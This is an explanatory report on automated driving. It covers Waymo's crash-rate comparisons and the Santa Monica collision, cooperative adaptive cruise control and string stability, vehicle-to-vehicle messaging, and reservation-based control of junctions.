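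Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a stricter standard of attention. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, which is more consistent than any real person. In computer reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the company put first its own software and then the NIEON driver in the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75 per cent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, while the NIEON driver avoided 62.5 per cent and reduced the risk by 84 per cent. Waymo reported that in earlier simulations its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one responding.

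These results come from the manufacturer's own simulations and depend on how the company modelled the human. For example, a model with a fixed reaction time can react too slowly, which makes the automated car look better than it is. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) describes one such model that began braking later than real drivers did in near misses. NIEON has a different limitation, which is that it covers only the response to a conflict that has already begun, so the simulated human starts with whatever speed and position the automated car had chosen.

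### The collision in Santa Monica

That limitation became important after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before the point of impact. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

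Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The company estimated that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Safety Board's preliminary account does not give an impact speed, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

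The difference between 6 and 14 mph implies only a small difference in reaction time. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car slows from 17 to 6 mph in about 3.6 metres, and from 17 to 14 mph in about 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds. If Waymo's figures are right, its car braked that much sooner than an attentive person would have, which is believable.

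The main objection is that a careful driver might have approached more slowly. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is examining whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. NHTSA's notice opening the investigation mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who saw all that might well have expected a child to run out.

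From 6 mph, the car needed only about another half metre to stop. If it had approached at 15 mph, its braking distance would have been about 0.9 metres shorter, so with the same reaction it would probably have stopped before reaching her. An attentive person driving at the posted 25 mph would have hit her before starting to brake. This rough arithmetic, which assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance each time, suggests that the car reacted faster than a person could but was still going slightly too fast for the street.

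Waymo and TU Delft have developed a model that could estimate how fast a careful driver would have been going in Santa Monica before the child appeared (Waymo, 2026). The model, called ReD (short for Reference Driver), simulates how a driver updates beliefs about what other people will do and chooses between braking and swerving. It can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether.

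### Crash rates over driverless miles

A single collision is little evidence of how often driverless cars crash. The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It compared Waymo cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, leaving out motorways.

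Counting the same kind of crash for automated vehicles and human drivers was hard, because companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies, 159 met that standard or might have done, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

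Waymo publishes a larger comparison covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than its benchmark, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95 per cent fewer with serious or fatal injuries. It derives the benchmark from police records, adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

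| Crash type | IIHS: Waymo rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) | Waymo: injury crashes, actual against expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) | 88 against 169, including crashes where the Waymo was hit |
| Being hit from behind | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) | Included above |
| Side-on and angled, or at junctions | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) | 15 against 404 |
| Single vehicle | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) | 2 against 72 |
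| Pedestrian | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 7 against 93 |
| Cyclist | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 against 65 |

The IIHS sample contains only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, which is why those intervals are so wide. In the same sample, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes.

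The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and counts only reported crashes, whereas Waymo concentrates on the busier streets its cars use and corrects for underreporting. Both approaches are defensible. The reduction in injury crashes there is 90 per cent with Waymo's benchmark and about 76 per cent with the IIHS figures, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

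Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, and notes that crash data on automated vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues concede that their choice of which crashes to count is subjective and that their method is unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data, so the results do not extend to driverless cars in general. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

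Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since there is nobody inside to get hurt. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no one on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect in the more severe crashes of several operators. Someone was injured in 66 per cent of the crashes with a human driver and 28 per cent of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when the car was occupied. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but Waymo's injury figure probably still overstates the benefit to an occupied car.

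There is not yet enough mileage to compare deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so Waymo's 50 million miles without one could easily be luck.

### How much of the gain comes from speed

No study separates the reduction in crashes due to quicker reactions from the reduction due to other causes. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot build a benchmark of sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles sober and impaired people drive. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Eric Teoh explained the finding by saying that the cars do not get distracted or drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, do not speed.

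Automatic emergency braking gives a rough idea of what faster reactions can do alone, since it adds a machine's reaction to a car that a person still drives. According to Waymo's summary of the evidence, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That is roughly one crash in eight, far below the 68 per cent reduction in the IIHS study. The comparison understates the value of a fast reaction, because emergency braking systems act only when a crash is close, to avoid false alarms.

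Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, they had 86 and 90 per cent fewer. Driver assistance therefore closed little of the gap, although not every recent car brakes automatically in every kind of conflict.

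In the Chandler simulations, an attentive human avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent, so a sober, attentive person could avoid five-sixths as many as the software. The difference reflects faster reactions, better sensing and a better choice of manoeuvre, and it still matters because people died in these crashes. The comparison leaves out crashes that the software avoided by not starting them, which had little to do with reaction speed.

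The types of crash that declined are consistent with this estimate. Single-vehicle crashes fell by 85 per cent in the IIHS study, and a car seldom leaves an empty road because its driver took 1.5 seconds to react instead of 0.3. Speeding, drinking and falling asleep are likelier causes. Obeying traffic lights and watching every direction at once probably help at junctions, where Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes. Fast braking should help most to prevent crashes into the vehicle in front, which fell by 91 per cent in the IIHS study. But many of these crashes happen because a driver is looking elsewhere or following too closely, so attention and a longer time gap account for part of the reduction.

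Fast braking could also cause crashes if a human driver behind cannot stop as quickly. The evidence so far does not show this. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes zero. Jang found that driverless cars in rear-end collisions were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact, which is some evidence that they do not tend to stop abruptly.

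### A fast response to a misread scene

Reaction speed helps only when the software has interpreted the situation correctly. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but NHTSA documented Waymo cars driving past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Quicker braking would not have helped, because the cars had time to stop but kept going. People can misread such a scene too, as a remote assistant did in Austin.

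Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said every car had the correction by 17 November 2025, but NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

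Automated vehicles have had trouble with hazards other than school buses. In May 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars because their software could let them drive onto flooded roads, and a recall over closed construction zones followed in June. Claims Journal reported that in July the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about driverless vehicles that had entered active emergency scenes or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones.

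Crash rates reflect few of these errors. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions with school buses or children, so the cars that passed stopped buses did not add to the crash count, however dangerous that was. Cars that share software are also likely to repeat a mistake wherever the same situation arises until engineers find a correction that works, whereas one human driver's misjudgement does not affect how other people drive.

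## Following distance when cars exchange messages

A car that brakes sooner can follow more closely, so a lane could hold more traffic. The distance it needs depends on how soon it detects that the car ahead is slowing. Radar, laser scanners and cameras detect a change in speed only after it has begun. Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, a short-range radio link between nearby cars, can transmit the braking command of the car ahead before the gap has changed.

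### From brake lights to braking messages

Brake lights show a human driver that the car ahead is braking, but the driver has to judge how hard by watching how fast the gap closes.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses a radar or laser scanner to measure the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. It controls the throttle and brakes to hold a gap the driver chose, while the driver steers. It cannot directly measure the deceleration of the car ahead, so software estimates it from successive speed readings, which adds delay and error.

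Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) keeps the sensor used in ordinary adaptive cruise control and adds messages about the leader's speed, acceleration and pedal commands. The following car can receive a braking command within 0.1 seconds of the leader's own brakes receiving it, and can start to respond before the leader has slowed measurably (Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu, 2014, *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*).

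The advantage of exchanging messages grows with the number of cars in a line. With adaptive cruise control (ACC), the third car can respond only to the second, which must first respond to the first. If each car takes 1.5 seconds to sense, process and act, the fourth car starts braking 4.5 seconds after the first, by which time it has travelled 135 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A radio message from the first car can reach all the others at nearly the same time.

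| | Human driver | ACC | CACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of braking | Brake lights | A change in measured distance or speed | The leader's braking command |
| Awareness of cars farther ahead | Often, by looking past the leader | Little or none | Yes, if those cars transmit |
| Time gap | About 1.4 s on average | 1.1 to 2.2 s | 0.6 to 1.1 s |

The time gap is the number of seconds between a vehicle and the one it follows. The table shows PATH's average gap for manual driving and the gap settings that PATH offered drivers in its test cars. People often follow more closely than the average, and 35 per cent of the manual following that PATH recorded was at gaps between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds.

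ACC and CACC normally hold the time gap constant, so the distance doubles when the speed doubles. In a tightly coupled platoon, the cars instead keep the same distance at every speed. This saves more road space and fuel but is much harder to control.

### Why delay sets a minimum gap

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes back along the line. Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls by 1 m/s in a regular rhythm, and each follower's speed swings 10 per cent more than that of the car ahead. The tenth follower then swings by 2.6 m/s. Engineers describe this with a transfer function G, the ratio of a car's speed change to that of the car ahead, and require

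|G(jω)| = |Vᵢ(jω)/Vᵢ₋₁(jω)| ≤ 1

for every frequency of oscillation ω, where Vᵢ is the speed change of car i. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) uses the same condition.

Delay makes the condition hard to meet. A follower that reacts late has already lost some of its gap, so it must brake harder than the leader to recover it, and the car behind must brake harder still. A longer gap can absorb the lost distance.

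A simple control rule makes the limit explicit. The follower's desired acceleration is

u = k₁(d − d₀ − Tv) + k₂(v_L − v) + γa_L

where d is the gap, d₀ the gap at standstill, T the time gap, v the follower's speed, and v_L and a_L the leader's speed and acceleration. The car corrects its gap with strength k₁ and matches the leader's speed with strength k₂. The last term is the radio message, to which the car gives a weight γ. In ordinary ACC, γ is zero.

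If the car's real acceleration lags behind the desired value by a time constant τ, and messages arrive instantly, the transfer function is

G(s) = (γs² + k₂s + k₁) / (τs³ + s² + (k₂ + k₁T)s + k₁)

with s = jω. For slow disturbances, keeping G at or below one requires

2k₂T + k₁T² ≥ 2(1 − γ)

A short gap therefore needs a strong response to speed differences. But if k₂ is too large, the lag makes the car overreact to quicker disturbances. When the gap correction k₁ is gentle, the ceiling on k₂ is about (1 − γ²)/2τ, and the two limits together give

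T ≥ 2τ/(1 + γ)

With a lag of 0.5 seconds, adaptive cruise control needs a time gap of at least 1.0 second to remain stable. If the car also uses the acceleration transmitted by its leader, the minimum falls towards 0.5 seconds as the weight on that acceleration rises towards one, even though the brakes respond no faster.

In practice, the link between cars adds its own delay, θ. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several minimum gaps, which depend on the control rule. One analysis gives a minimum of τ when the controller gives the message full weight and it arrives without delay, and another gives τ + θ when the lag is uncertain. Engineers can also choose settings that tolerate a known, constant delay, as *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026)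 does in a mathematical analysis.

If the following distance is fixed, the time gap is zero, and no choice of k₁, k₂ and γ meets the condition once the car has any lag. *A Review on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) Systems* (2018) also concludes that a fixed distance cannot guarantee string stability if each car uses data only from the car directly ahead. Platoons that hold a fixed distance therefore usually need messages from the first vehicle as well.

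### Strings of cars on real roads

In *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, Milanés and Shladover (2014) drove four Infiniti M56 cars in line on public roads. The lead car repeatedly sped up and slowed down by a few metres per second, accelerating and braking at no more than about 1 m/s². With the factory adaptive cruise control (ACC), each car overshot the speed of the one ahead, and the overshoot grew down the line. With cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), at a gap of 0.6 seconds, the cars followed smoothly.

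Milanés and Shladover fitted transfer functions to the recordings, which allow a direct check of the stability condition. At the worst frequency, a cycle of roughly 15 seconds, the fitted ACC functions magnify the leader's speed swing 1.3 times in the second car, 2.3 times in the third and about nine times in the fourth. The figure for the fourth car is the least certain because that car's behaviour was difficult to fit. The CACC cars behaved like a simple lag, which does not magnify disturbances at any frequency.

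In a simulation based on these results, the lead car slowed from 30 to 26 m/s and the fifth ACC car dropped to 20 m/s. The tenth would have stopped if nobody had switched the system off. People who rode in the fourth car during the road tests found its behaviour uncomfortable, and Milanés and Shladover thought a driver would probably take over. They also noted that this factory system was more stable than some of its competitors.

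In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) collected data from more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 models from two makes. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

Seven identical cars then followed a leader at 50 mph. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked more than the one ahead, until the last had slowed by about 25 mph. This put it below the minimum speed for its adaptive cruise control, which handed control back to the driver. That driver had done nothing wrong and was following an ordinary car, but the six cars in between had amplified the leader's slowdown.

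Long delays contributed to this, but the cars also responded too gently to speed differences, perhaps because a stronger response feels jerky. The values of k₁, k₂ and T that Gunter and colleagues estimated for the cars give between about 0.3 and 0.9 in the condition for slow disturbances, where a string-stable ACC needs at least 2. The cars would therefore have amplified slow disturbances even with instant sensors and brakes. Milanés and Shladover warn that retuning an ACC for string stability may make it less pleasant to use.

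Gunter and colleagues point out that an unstable ACC system might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, though they did not test this. In an earlier study of one electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that moderately long lines of string-unstable cars could still damp some disturbances.

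Research vehicles have since followed each other at gaps well below 0.6 seconds. Massow and colleagues report that the shortest string-stable gap in a road experiment is 0.25 seconds, with identical cars and messages that took 0.04 seconds to arrive. For a mix of different cars, the shortest tested gap is 0.3 seconds. Their own controller kept ordinary petrol and hybrid cars less than 3 metres apart as they pulled away from standstill. It does not guarantee string stability, so they limit the length of the line. Each car adds one to a count and passes it back, and if the count is too high, the car receiving it switches from a fixed distance to a time gap.

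### How many more cars fit in a lane

At steady speed v, a lane can carry

3600/(T + L/v)

vehicles an hour, where L is the length of a car plus its standstill gap. With v = 30 m/s and L = 7 metres, each car takes 0.23 seconds to pass over its own length and standstill gap. A time gap of 1.5 seconds then gives about 2,080 vehicles an hour, and 0.6 seconds gives about 4,320.

This capacity assumes that every car follows at the same gap and nobody changes lane. Shladover, Lu and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII*, simulated traffic using the gaps that members of the public had chosen in PATH's test cars. When every simulated vehicle had CACC, capacity rose to about 4,000 vehicles an hour, nearly twice that of manual driving. In the formula, that capacity corresponds to an average gap of about 0.67 seconds, which is plausible because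 drivers in the PATH experiment chose 0.6 or 0.7 seconds for 80 per cent of their following time, according to *Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event*.

The gain stays small until many cars have CACC, because a car can use the short gap only behind another car that transmits. If half of all cars have CACC and they mix at random, only a quarter of all cars are CACC cars following another CACC car. The simulation therefore also included ordinary cars with a cheap radio that broadcasts their position and speed. This let CACC cars follow them closely, although the ordinary cars still could not use the short gap themselves.

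The formula makes the effect easy to estimate. The table assumes random mixing, a gap of 0.6 seconds for a CACC car behind a transmitting car, and 1.5 seconds for every other car.

| Share of cars with CACC | Capacity if other cars are silent | Capacity if other cars transmit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,080 | 2,080 |
| 20% | 2,120 | 2,320 |
| 50% | 2,390 | 2,810 |
| 80% | 3,110 | 3,550 |
| 100% | 4,320 | 4,320 |

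The simulation showed the same pattern, with smaller increases at intermediate shares, and the cheap radios gave a useful improvement. In the table, a 50 per cent share raises capacity by only 15 per cent if the other cars don't transmit, and by 35 per cent if they do. The first people to pay for CACC get very little from it, and much of the later benefit goes to other road users, which weakens the incentive to buy it.

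In PATH's simulations, adaptive cruise control (ACC) without messages between cars had little effect on road capacity, even when most cars used it. Those simulations predate the road tests in which ACC cars amplified disturbances.

### The person in the following vehicle

At 30 m/s, a gap of 0.6 seconds is 18 metres. If the automation fails just as the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², a driver who takes 1.25 seconds to react starts braking with 12.5 metres left. The gap is then closing at nearly 9 m/s. If both cars brake equally hard from that point, they collide about 1.4 seconds later at a relative speed of about 31 km/h. To avoid the collision by braking alone, the driver would have to slow at about 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve.

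A person can handle gentler braking by the leader. At 2 m/s², for example, the same driver starts braking with more than 16 metres left and has time to recover. The danger therefore lies mainly in a hard stop that coincides with a failure. During the first second of such a stop, the driver is nominally on the loop but cannot in practice intervene.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2017) tested drivers using cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) in a simulated emergency that required them to intervene. Drivers' preferred time gap had no significant effect on whether they avoided a collision, and those who followed closely tended to intervene sooner. They may pay more attention because the car ahead looks near. These results are somewhat reassuring, but only about the first hours of use.

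The decisions left to the person are mostly slower ones. A driver can choose a longer gap in rain, leave the line of cars on seeing smoke far ahead, or switch the system off when the car behaves oddly. Like a fleet manager's rules, these decisions set the conditions for the automatic braking, and they help most before anything has gone wrong.

The automation also has limited room. If it takes 0.3 seconds to begin braking, it uses 9 of the 18 metres when both cars brake to a stop equally hard. The remaining 9 metres are enough to avoid a collision if the follower's braking is up to about 12 per cent weaker than the leader's. Worn tyres or a heavy load could weaken braking by that much, so a message about how hard each vehicle can brake may matter as much as one that it is braking.

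In the platoons planned by SARTRE, a European project that ran from 2009 to 2012, a professional driver with extra training would drive a lorry or bus at the front, and the vehicles behind would drive automatically. The lead driver's steering and braking would in effect control the whole platoon. For safety, heavy vehicles would always travel ahead of lighter ones. The people in the following vehicles had to remain available to take over if the platoon broke up, which might happen when they were only a few metres from the vehicle ahead.

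The main attraction for trucks is saving fuel, because following more closely reduces air resistance. Caltrans, California's transport department, reported on PATH trials in which closer gaps and better trailer aerodynamics contributed significantly to fuel economy. Truck drivers also used the system in public traffic on Californian freeways.

Commercial interest has been weaker. Shladover and colleagues' 2014 report describes a Japanese project, Energy ITS, that developed an automated platoon of four trucks. Freight companies saw no need for it, and its high level of automation required expensive duplicate parts. In interviews for CHAUFFEUR, an earlier European project, fleet operators refused to change their routes just to platoon with another company's trucks. The fuel saved also depends heavily on a truck's position in the line, so a platoon needs a financial agreement as well.

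### Lost messages

A car that relies on messages needs a safe response when they stop. The first precaution is to send them often. If ten messages are sent each second and three in ten are lost at random, the chance that any five in a row are all lost, leaving half a second of silence, is only about 1 in 400. Real losses are less random, because a lorry between two aerials can block a whole series of messages.

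Engineers disagree about which cars should exchange messages. PATH's controller used messages from both the car directly ahead and the first car in the line, which gives earlier warning and better stability. Massow and colleagues use only the car directly ahead, because messages from farther away have to get past the vehicles in between. This means accepting weaker stability and shorter platoons, which seems sensible for a few cars at low speed but not for a long line on a motorway.

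If the link fails, the car can fall back on its radar. A controller by Jeroen Ploeg of the Dutch research organisation TNO estimates the leader's acceleration from radar readings until messages resume. The estimate arrives later than the message would have, so a longer failure requires a longer gap. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for a Platoon of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) calculates stability limits for the same controller with and without messages. ACC, the mode without messages, needs a gap about 2.3 times as long as one of the modes that use them.

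A car following at 0.6 seconds would then have to open its gap to about 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s that is another 23 metres, which takes more than ten seconds if the car drops back at 2 m/s. If it drops back faster, it sends a disturbance down the line. Until the gap has opened, the car is too close for its own sensors to keep the string stable, so designers most need to test a hard stop during that time.

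### False messages

A false report of hard braking could make a line of cars stop unnecessarily. The usual defence is for each radio to sign its messages using digital credentials, and for receivers to ignore any message without a valid signature. USDOT, the US transport department, wants two providers of its Security Credential Management System to demonstrate credentials that work together, but lists this among its goals for 2032 to 2036.

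A signature proves which device sent a message, but the device may have a faulty sensor or be controlled by an attacker. Massow and colleagues therefore prefer messages from the car directly ahead, which the follower can check against its own radar or camera. They also suggest that a car could flash an identity code with its rear lights, so the follower's camera can match the message to the right vehicle.

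A braking message is valuable because it arrives before the following car's radar can detect a change in speed, so waiting for the radar to confirm it would lose that advantage. One workable compromise is to begin braking gently when the message arrives and brake harder once the radar confirms it. This gives up part of the advantage in a real emergency to limit the harm from a false message.

### Mixed traffic

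Most cars will not transmit messages for years. Besides fitting cheap radios to ordinary cars, road authorities could group the equipped cars in one lane. Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020), in *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane*, describe the gains from CACC as marginal when few cars have it, and study a lane reserved for CACC cars as a solution. The lane would let more of these cars follow one another, but it would take road space from everyone else while equipped cars are still rare.

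Another difficulty arises when an unequipped car cuts into an 18-metre gap, separating the follower from the car whose messages it was using. Ploeg's controller can then switch to ordinary ACC and open a longer gap behind the car that cut in. Drivers like that short gaps discourage cutting in, but short gaps also leave less room when someone does it anyway.

Some evidence indicates that cooperation between cars works outside the test track. Calvert and van Arem (2020) report a field test of cars with cooperative adaptive cruise control on an ordinary main road with other traffic. The cars operated well and could follow more closely than human drivers. Avedisov, Bansal and Orosz (2022), in *Impacts of Connected Automated Vehicles on Freeway Traffic Patterns*, tested an automated car with two human-driven cars that transmitted their movements. They concluded that information from farther ahead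 may benefit traffic flow, which suggests that cars people still drive can help automated ones.

### What is on the road in 2026

V2V communication has long been expected to arrive soon. The United States set aside radio spectrum for it in 1999, then gave part of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses in 2020, according to the GAO (2022), the auditor of the US Congress. The FCC, which regulates radio, kept the frequencies from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz for transport and required a switch from DSRC, a technology related to Wi-Fi, to C-V2X, which is derived from mobile phone technology. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* reported that the draft rules allowed two years to phase out DSRC radios. It was reasonable for carmakers to wait to see which technology would be adopted.

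The United States still has far to go. By 2036, USDOT wants six carmakers to have a total of 20 production models that can use the band for safety. Its plan also covers communication with roadside equipment and uses the broader term vehicle-to-everything, or V2X. In Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?*, a consultant doubted whether carmakers would take part. The industry association ITS America still listed removing regulatory barriers among its aims for 2026 in its programme, *V2X & Connected Transportation*.

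Europe has gone somewhat further with warnings. The eighth-generation Volkswagen Golf, launched in 2019, has a V2V radio that can alert the driver to hazards such as a broken-down car. Warning the driver is much less demanding than controlling the gap, because a late or missing warning leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the radio. CACC remains largely a research technology, and Massow and colleagues were still fitting it to test cars in October 2026.

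Robotaxis do not depend on V2V communication. Almost none of the vehicles around them send V2V messages, so an ADS that needed messages to follow safely could not operate in today's traffic. Waymo's driverless cars already drive in this traffic, using their own sensors to detect when another car is slowing. A robotaxi fleet could add V2V later to shorten its following distances, but it would still need enough sensing and braking ability to follow safely when the messages stop.

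## Junctions and traffic jams under machine coordination

Following distance involves only one car and the next, but some decisions involve many cars at once, such as which cars cross a busy junction first and how fast traffic on a congested motorway should move to avoid a jam. No driver could make these decisions alone. Today they depend on traffic lights, speed limits and the habits of thousands of drivers. Researchers have tried having software make them instead, mainly in simulation for junctions, but also in real traffic for motorways.

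### Booking a path through a junction

A red light can hold up a whole queue to let one car cross. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposed replacing the light with a booking system. An approaching automated car radios its arrival time, speed, size and ability to accelerate and brake to a computer at the junction, called the intersection manager. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If every tile is free when the car needs it, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation specifying how the car must accelerate as it crosses. If another car has already booked any of them, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows down and tries again. No car may enter without a reservation, and the basic rule is first come, first served.

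Suppose cars A and B are approaching a crossroads from different sides at the speed limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h), and each is 10 seconds away. Their paths cross on a 3-metre patch of road that begins 6 metres into the junction for A and 12 metres for B. A's request arrives first. A is 4.5 metres long, so it will occupy the patch from 10.4 to 10.9 seconds, and the manager reserves the patch for that time. B would reach the patch at 10.8 seconds, so the manager refuses its request. B then slows to 14 m/s for the last 100 metres, which delays its arrival by about half a second. When B asks again, it would reach the patch at about 11.3 seconds, after A has left, so the manager confirms. At a traffic light, one of the two would usually have had to stop.

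Sensors and brakes are imprecise, so the manager adds a safety margin around each car. It also keeps cars about a second apart where they leave the junction, because a fast car could otherwise come out right behind a slow one that has just turned. A lost message delays a car but does not cause a collision, since a car cannot enter the junction without a confirmation.

Dresner and Stone simulated a junction with three lanes on each of four approaches. With a system that let cars book their way through, the average delay rose to about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. A stop sign delayed cars by about 3 seconds more than the minimum in light traffic, and by more as traffic grew. In a simpler simulation with one lane each way, the heaviest traffic overwhelmed every traffic light they tried, with cycles of 10 to 50 seconds. A booking system that divided the junction into only four tiles handled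 the same traffic with less than a tenth of a second of delay.

These results come from favourable conditions. The speed limit was 90 km/h, every car obeyed the manager, and nobody was on foot.

### Human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists

A human driver cannot book tiles, so Dresner and Stone combined the booking system with ordinary lights. When a lane has a green light, the manager treats every tile that a car from that lane might use as occupied, whether or not a car is there. An automated car facing a red light may still cross if the tiles it needs are free.

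When half the drivers were human, automated cars had slightly shorter delays than human drivers, who waited no longer than at an ordinary light. The large gain came only when fewer than about one driver in ten was human. The green light could then move round one lane at a time, which left most of the junction free for automated cars to book. But a human driver might have to wait while eleven other lanes each had a green light. With 5 per cent human drivers, the average delay across all drivers fell sharply, but in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than they would at today's lights. Dresner and Stone think the benefit to the other 95 per cent far outweighs these longer waits, though people who can't afford an automated car might well disagree.

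Pedestrians and cyclists are a bigger problem. Dresner and Stone would give them push-button signals, but their simulations include neither group. At 1.2 m/s, a person needs more than 17 seconds to cross six lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. The manager has to keep cars off the crossing during that time, and a car that arrives at the wrong moment may wait many times the simulated average. In a busy town centre, people would press the button so often that the booking system would lose much of its advantage.

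### When something goes wrong in the junction

The system saves time by letting cars pass very close to one another. In the simulation, a car entering the junction ignores the other cars its sensors detect there, because a normal pass looks like an imminent collision. To test the effect of a breakdown, Dresner and Stone made one car stop abruptly in a six-lane version of the junction, with ten cars arriving every second.

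| Response of the manager | Average number of cars crashed |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9 |
| Stops granting reservations | 3.2 |
| Also warns all cars, and every car receives the warning | 1.8 |

The better results depend on the manager detecting the crash at once. When detection took five seconds, about as many cars crashed as when no car received the warning.

Dresner and Stone argue that the system would still be safer overall, even if crashes involved more cars than they do today. They cite a US report attributing over 95 per cent of crashes to driver error, which automated cars would remove. Their argument depends on the software adding few errors of its own. Robotaxis have passed stopped school buses and driven onto flooded roads, so this is hard to take for granted, and a junction with such small margins would leave less room to recover from a mistake.

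### Where traffic lights do better

A booking system can use any rule, including one that imitates a traffic light, so the best rule does at least as well as a light. But *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives three cases in which the first-come, first-served rule does worse than a light.

In the simplest example, a three-lane main road meets a one-lane side road. Within 12 seconds, twelve cars arrive on the main road and four on the side road, twice what the junction can handle. A well-timed light lets the main road go first, so the four side-road cars wait 12 seconds each, or 48 seconds in total. First come, first served gives both roads a turn, even though each side-road car uses as much capacity as three main-road cars. Twelve of the sixteen cars now wait, and the total delay is 96 seconds. The longest wait is 12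 seconds in both cases, so the supposedly fair rule does not shorten it.

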